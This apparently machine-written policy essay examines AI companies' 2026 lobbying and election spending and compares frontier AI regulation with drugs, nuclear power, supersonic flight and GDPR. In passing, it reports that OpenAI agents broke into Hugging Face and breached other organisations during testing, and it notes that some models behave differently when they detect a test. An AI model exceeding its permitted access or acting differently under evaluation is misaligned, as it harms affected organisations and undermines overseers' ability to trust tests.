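Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. According to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million from July to September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. These figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, which make the companies hard to compare but should not change the sum of their filings. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent more than all three, at $5.9 million.

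These are small sums for the companies. Anthropic's spending equals about 16 minutes of its revenue in the same quarter. The filings list subjects, such as export controls for Anthropic and protection from antitrust law for OpenAI, but not the wording a company asked for. They can show that a company tried to influence a bill, but rarely whether it succeeded.

Election spending was much larger. Most of it passed through super PACs, groups that may spend without limit on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates:

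| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Main donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave about half |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

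The amounts raised come from election records reviewed in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The other figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which uses Public First's own figure for what the group spent. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated groups before the election, including groups that do not disclose their donors. Campaign Legal Center wants tighter limits on such spending.

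Leading the Future's higher rate of success means little, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. The contested races are more informative:

- Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First $15 million for him.
- Scott Wiener won a House seat in California. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.
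- Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's AI law, won a House seat with Public First's help.
- Darline Graham, a Republican senator, lost in South Carolina despite $4.8 million from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a related group.
- Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, both Republicans backed by Leading the Future, lost their House races.

The side that spent less won the Bores race, so money alone cannot explain the result. The two networks also avoided most close contests in November. The Intercept found in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to a summary in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Public hostility to data centres had made the industry's support a liability for some candidates.

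Winning candidates do not always support what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. But the group can block federal legislation without a majority. AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, as its spokesman Jesse Hunt noted, so 41 senators can stop a bill by refusing to end debate. Election spending is therefore more useful for blocking a law that would slow AI development than for passing a new one, and a group that wants stricter rules has to win far more seats to get the same value from its money.

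### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

On 9 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company wants developers to pass an alignment evaluation before deployment, and observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

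Most of these rules would cost OpenAI little. Lehane writes that the company already monitors its Astra model throughout its work and requires an alignment evaluation before using it more widely inside the company. A law requiring the same would mainly raise costs for rivals that do less. OpenAI also wants developers to be required to notify organisations whose security their models breach during testing, which would close a gap in California's SB 53. Here too, OpenAI had already begun doing what it proposed, having notified more than 100 organisations.

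Lehane also calls for shared safety standards that determine when development should slow or stop, and says that safety should come first if a developer cannot meet them without slowing down. A binding standard of that kind would restrain scaling and could cost a leading developer billions in delayed revenue. But Lehane proposes no particular standard and endorses no particular federal bill. OpenAI was more specific about the duties that would cost less.

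OpenAI also endorsed four California bills that day, all of which the legislature had already passed. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, Newsom signed two of them the same day: SB 813, on independent assessors, and AB 1405, on auditors. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) explains that SB 813 does not oblige any developer to commission an assessment, and that from 2029 AB 1405 will require registered auditors to carry out the audits it covers. Lehane acknowledges that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of the bills and that it changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities.

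Meanwhile, company president Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, which was on the other side. He backed out of a second donation of the same size after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. The donations were personal, but they make it harder to know what sort of law OpenAI's leaders would accept.

Anthropic has been more consistent since 2025. It backed SB 53 and put about $40 million into Public First. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy" based on fear. Anthropic might well gain if the law forced less careful rivals to match its safety spending. But the accusation fits SB 53 poorly, because the law's main duties start at $500 million in revenue, which excludes most start-ups. Anthropic described the law as formalising what leading developers already did, so it gave up little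 by supporting it. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic was still free to drop its pledge to pause.

How much a rule favours large companies depends on the fixed costs of compliance and the threshold at which the rule applies. Suppose compliance cost every developer $50 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for OpenAI at a run rate of $50 billion, 10% for a company earning $500 million, and more than a small start-up's entire revenue. If the rule applied only to companies with revenue above $500 million, the start-up would pay nothing. A company just below the threshold would have a reason to stay there, but it would be far from competing with OpenAI. Lehane also wants the federal rules to apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". If Congress followed that advice, the rules could hardly exclude small rivals, though they might still hurt a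 mid-sized developer such as Mistral.

Supporting a rule that imposed a new burden on the company would be a stronger sign of sincerity. Anthropic's argument for a statutory power to block unsafe deployments comes closer to this than its support for SB 53, because officials had used a similar power against its own models. Support for an enforceable limit on the pace of development would be a stronger sign still. Both companies favour such a limit in principle, but neither has published legislative text that includes one.

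### The regulators' resources

Developers can influence how officials apply a law as well as its content, especially when the regulator is small. The AI Office had 36 people in its evaluation unit in the summer of 2026, before the Commission announced 38 more staff for the Office. In the first quarter of the year, Alphabet, Google's parent company, employed 88 lobbyists in Washington alone, and six leading AI companies employed 307, according to Fortune (2026). Those lobbyists also work on taxes, competition and other matters, so the comparison overstates the companies' effort on AI, but it gives an idea of how many more people they can send to a meeting than a regulator can.

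The gap in money is wider. For the 2024 fiscal year, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute that became CAISI. Anthropic spent an estimated $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $10 million every seven hours. CAISI does not have to match that, because testing a model costs far less than training it. But thorough tests of agents require a lot of computing and skilled staff, and a developer can offer those staff much higher pay. An office that depends on the developer for access, computing and explanations will find it hard to reject the developer's account of its model.

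Congress or the EU could reduce that dependence by charging developers for supervision. A levy of 0.1% on the current annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would raise about $118 million a year, nearly 12 times the 2024 allowance, at a negligible cost to the companies. But the regulator's budget would then grow with the companies' revenue, so the regulator would benefit from the growth it might need to restrain. To avoid this, legislators would have to set the amount independently of revenue.

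## Where have governments restrained a profitable technology before?

A regulator can restrain companies that are far richer than it is. Governments regulated prescription drugs, nuclear power, supersonic airliners and the trade in personal data when each was profitable or seemed about to be. In each case other factors also contributed, so the fall in activity is easier to measure than the share that regulation caused.

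### Prescription drugs

In the 1950s, American drug companies competed mainly by launching new patented medicines. A 1938 law required them to show that a drug was safe, but they could start selling it if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object by a deadline, normally 60 days. Congress tightened the law in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. The 1962 changes required companies to prove that a drug worked before they could sell it, removed the FDA's deadline, and gave the agency control over human trials.

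The control over trials addressed a gap. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market, but Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that doctors had received over 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. American women who took thalidomide from domestic sources gave birth to ten babies with deformities.

The number of new chemical entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient never sold before, then fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the flow of new drugs depended on prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. He projected this relationship forward and estimated that 41 new drugs a year would have appeared without the law. He attributed the whole shortfall of 25 a year to the law.

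According to Seidman's summary, Peltzman also estimated that consumers saved about $100 million a year by avoiding ineffective drugs, but lost $300–400 million because fewer drugs and less information reached them, and another $50 million because competition weakened. Peltzman compared the net loss to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. The estimate leaves out safety, which he treated separately and much more speculatively.

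The FDA told a Senate hearing in 1973 that the decline had begun before the law and that the number of important new drugs had stayed stable. The first point is correct. Introductions peaked at 63 in 1959 and had dropped to 27 just before the law passed, so the later fall from that low point is about 40%, not 60%. Under Peltzman's model, weaker demand accounts for the earlier drop, and introductions should then have recovered, but they never did. On the second point, Peltzman replied that an unpublished version of the FDA's list showed a significant decline in important drugs.

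Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas made a more serious criticism in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Peltzman's model includes only influences on demand, so it counts any change in supply as an effect of the law. Companies might have used up the easiest discoveries, become more cautious after thalidomide, or adopted costlier safety tests as the science improved. Grabowski and colleagues therefore compared the United States with Britain, which had similar companies and medical standards but did not require proof of efficacy until 1971.

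Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American productivity would otherwise have followed the British path, the 1962 American drug law roughly halved it. In statistical models, regulation raised the average cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase. The British figures start only two years before the American law, so the comparison is fragile. But Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies also had to meet American rules to sell in the United States, so the method may understate the law's effect.

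The law led American drug companies to introduce fewer new drugs, but they still increased their research spending severalfold. If frontier AI followed the same pattern, an approval rule would lead to fewer models on sale and more money spent on each one.

Some of the delay came from the way the FDA worked. Its average review time rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. It approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, which several of its staff attributed to one official with the power to block them. Later reforms shortened the wait but still required drugs to be approved. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) describes a 1992 law under which companies paid fees and the FDA accepted performance targets. It cites a study that found large benefits to consumers and little loss of safety.

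### Nuclear power

American utilities ordered reactors in the 1960s and early 1970s because nuclear power looked like the cheapest new source of steady electricity. They needed one federal licence to build a plant and another to run it, and regulators often changed the safety rules during construction. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no operating licences for ten months and required approved evacuation plans.

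The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) counts 100 reactors that utilities had cancelled by the end of 1982, or 45% of all the capacity they had ever ordered. Utilities could give several reasons for one cancellation:

| Reason given | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecast of electricity demand | About half |
| Difficulty raising money | 44, including 5 for this reason alone |
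| Regulatory change and uncertainty | 37, never for this reason alone |
| Other power sources had become cheaper | 18 |
| A state refused to certify the plant | 6 |

Utilities had a motive to blame regulators instead of their own forecasts, so the agency checked the reasons they gave against industry data. It concluded that the regulatory climate alone did not justify cancelling a plant, but could become decisive by lengthening construction and raising costs. In the six state refusals, officials forced the cancellations directly, though sometimes because they too thought demand was too low.

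The timing also suggests that the decline began for economic reasons. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* reports that by September 1974 utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine as demand weakened and they ran short of money. According to The Wilson Quarterly, they cancelled 40 orders in the four years before Three Mile Island and another 61 afterwards. The accident and the rules that followed it therefore cannot have started the decline, though they probably deepened it.

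It is unclear how much safety regulation raised the cost of building nuclear plants in the United States. *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, a study by the Energy Information Administration, found that the cost per kilowatt, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $700 for plants begun in 1966–67 to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974–75. About three-quarters of the increase came from using more labour, materials and equipment. New safety rules led to some of this extra work and poor management to some of it, since utilities that managed their own construction had lower costs. The agency could not separate the two effects because there is no direct measure of the amount of regulation.

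Interest rates complicate the dispute further, since a delay costs more when borrowing is expensive. If a utility had spent $2 billion on a plant, a three-year delay would add about $185 million in interest at 3% a year and about $660 million at 10%. The regulator that caused the delay and the central bank that raised the rate would share responsibility for the difference, and no calculation can divide it cleanly between them.

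Coal, oil and gas plants faced the same fall in demand, but utilities cancelled only about 23,000 megawatts of that capacity, compared with nearly 110,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity. This suggests that nuclear power had problems of its own. These included regulation, but also the high initial cost and long construction time that made reactors especially vulnerable when money was short.

Utilities had spent about $10 billion on the cancelled nuclear plants, and customers and taxpayers bore most of the loss. The Energy Information Administration thought that many of the plants would have saved money if completed, mainly by replacing electricity from oil and gas. By 1984, one plant in Washington state was 60% complete after an investment of $2.1 billion. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described nuclear power that year as an option that no utility would seriously consider.

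A rule's effect can depend heavily on a company's finances. In nuclear power, extra cost and delay did the most damage to companies that were already struggling to borrow. Anthropic has large cash reserves and could absorb a delay that would have ended a utility's project. The same rule might restrain Anthropic much more if its revenue stopped growing while its computing bills kept coming due.

### Supersonic flight

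Airlines hoped in the 1960s that passengers would pay more to cross a continent or an ocean in half the time. But supersonic aircraft produce a loud boom along their whole path, so in April 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over American land, except for authorised tests. The ban achieved its immediate aim. Concorde, the British-French airliner, carried passengers across the Atlantic faster than sound from 1976 but never flew at that speed across the United States.

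The ban alone cannot explain why supersonic travel failed. Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concordes in January 1973, three months before the ban took effect. The government had proposed the ban in 1970, however, so the airlines may have expected it. Concorde carried about 100 passengers and burned roughly as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a Boeing 747, which had about four times as many seats. Oil prices rose steeply at the end of 1973. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003.

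The Soviet supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, flew a domestic route that the American ban did not affect, yet its passenger service ended in 1978 after 55 flights. Safety and reliability problems contributed, so the case is only a rough test of the economics.

The losses from the ban on supersonic flight over land depend on what manufacturers would have built without it. In *Make America Boom Again* (2016), Dourado and Hammond argue that the ban removed the incentive to develop quieter designs, because it applied even to aircraft with a faint boom. The rule limited speed, although the harm came from noise. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal it and set a noise standard instead. A limit on training compute could have the same fault, because it would also forbid large training runs that would have been safe.

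### Data protection in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It required companies that profited from collecting personal data, often to sell advertising, to have a legal basis such as consent and to let people see and delete their records. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies do not need general approval before handling data.

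The largest reported effect of the GDPR is on mobile apps. Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave and halved the number of new ones. Their economic model puts the long-run loss to consumers at about a third of the value they had got from apps, before counting any gain in privacy. Little-used apps count the same as popular ones in the figures for exits and new apps. The study also relies on comparing one store over time, so other changes Google made in those years could account for part of the result.

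*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, a 2018 working paper by Jia, Jin and Wagman, compared venture investment in the EU and the United States before and after the regulation took effect. It found 17.6% fewer deals in the EU relative to the United States, and 39.6% less money in the average deal. The comparison controls for influences that affected both markets, such as a worldwide change in investors' mood, but not for a boom confined to the United States. The data also cover only the first months after the regulation took effect, when some investors may have been waiting.

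Large technology suppliers gained market share, at least for a while, after the EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers used by over 27,000 websites. A week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop smaller suppliers, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook accounting for much of the increase. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, but they persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

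The regulation also seems to have reduced computing. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024) used a cloud provider's records to compare similar companies in the EU and the United States. Two years after the regulation took effect, the EU companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computation than would be expected from the US companies' usage. However, these were ordinary business customers, and Google and Meta went on to train frontier models under the same law. The thresholds in the main frontier AI laws would also spare small companies most of this burden.

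### The conditions that made restraint work

Governments obtained clear compliance on drugs and supersonic flight, and a patchier result on data. Nuclear licensing was strict, but its effect is hard to separate from the economics. The cases differ in ways that help explain this:

| | Checkable act | Suppliers | Approval needed first | Foreign rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Selling a named product | Dozens of large companies | Yes | Weak: foreign companies needed the same approval |
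| Nuclear power | Building and running a plant | Four main US reactor makers | Yes, twice | Weak: plants had to be near their customers |
| Supersonic flight | Flying too fast over land | One Western airliner | Banned outright | Weak: the ban covered foreign airlines |
| Personal data | Hard to see from outside | Millions of companies | No | Mixed: foreign companies are covered but harder to police |
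| Frontier AI | Selling: easy. Training: partly. Internal use: hard | A handful | Not in the EU or the US | Strong |

Frontier AI meets the condition of few suppliers better than drugs did, because few companies develop frontier models and few make the chips they use. An agency could identify every frontier developer, while no data protection authority can identify every company it supervises.

Regulators can also easily check whether a company is selling a model. Training is less visible, though inspectors could count chips. In 1962 Congress regulated human trials of drugs, the stage at which an unfinished product could first hurt people. It did not try to regulate laboratory research, which is the equivalent of training a model. For frontier AI, the nearest equivalent to a human trial is a test in which agents might reach the internet. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face began in such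 a test.

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires frontier AI models to be approved before sale. The White House considered drug-style approval in May 2026 but did not adopt it. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval system for frontier AI and recommends steps that governments should take before applying it. The history of the FDA supports preparing first, since the agency had been reviewing the safety of new drugs since 1938 when Congress added the requirement to prove efficacy. CAISI tests frontier models by agreement but has never had to decide whether one may be sold.

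The comparison with AI is weakest on foreign rivalry. In the three older cases, governments controlled something that companies could not take elsewhere: a national market, a site near customers or the airspace over a country. A rule on selling AI models in the United States or the EU would have the same advantage, but companies could avoid a rule on training by moving the training abroad. Even with drugs, some activity moved. Grabowski and colleagues found that after 1962 American companies launched a growing share of their discoveries in Britain first, or only there.

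The strength of demand may matter as much as any of these conditions. Reactors and supersonic airliners had poor commercial prospects by the time the strictest rules arrived, so those cases are weak evidence about whether a government can stop a technology that investors badly want. Drugs remained profitable, but governments controlled which drugs companies could sell, not how much they spent on research. Investors' enthusiasm for AI in 2026 is closer to their enthusiasm for drugs than to their interest in reactors in 1980.

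### Where the comparison breaks down

An unapproved drug or an unfinished reactor earns its owner nothing, but a frontier model can be valuable to its developer before release because it can write software and help with research. Suppose a developer waited 27 months for approval, as drug companies did after 1967, and its unreleased model made its researchers 30% more productive. By the time the model went on sale, the developer would have done about eight months of extra research with it. Requiring approval only for release would therefore leave part of the reward for scaling intact.

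Developers still need sales. Anthropic could not meet its computing commitments for long without customers, so a delay would hurt it even if its research went well. A delay would hurt Google much less, since Google can pay for research from its other businesses.

AI is also harder to test than drugs. A drug trial gives a fixed compound to some patients and withholds it from others, then compares a result chosen in advance. Even so, a statistical consultant to the FDA told Seidman that none of the tests he examined would pass if the agency applied the highest standards. An AI model's abilities depend on the tools it can use, the instructions it receives and how long it may work, and its developer can change all of these after approval. Testers may miss a dangerous ability because they didn't prompt the model in the right way, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

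Tests are easier to repeat with AI, though. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 attempts, testers need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. A drug company would have to recruit 30,000 patients and follow them for months, while an AI developer can run 30,000 short tasks in a day or so. The result is reliable only if the tasks resemble those the model will be given in use, and they might not include the conditions that lead to an accident as unusual as the Hugging Face intrusion.

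AI may also speed up its own development, which no drug or reactor could do. The FDA could take 27 months to review a drug because the drug stayed the same throughout. Suppose the ability of the best models, by some measure, doubles every 12 months. A year-long approval process then keeps the public one doubling behind the developer. If AI research assistants cut the doubling time to four months, the same process would keep the public three doublings behind, and the regulator would be examining a model that its developer had long since replaced.

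With faster development, each month of delay would hold back more capability, so a regulator could prevent more harm with a short delay than the FDA could with a long one. The developer would also lose more from the delay, so it would have a stronger reason to resist, move its work elsewhere or keep its best model for itself.
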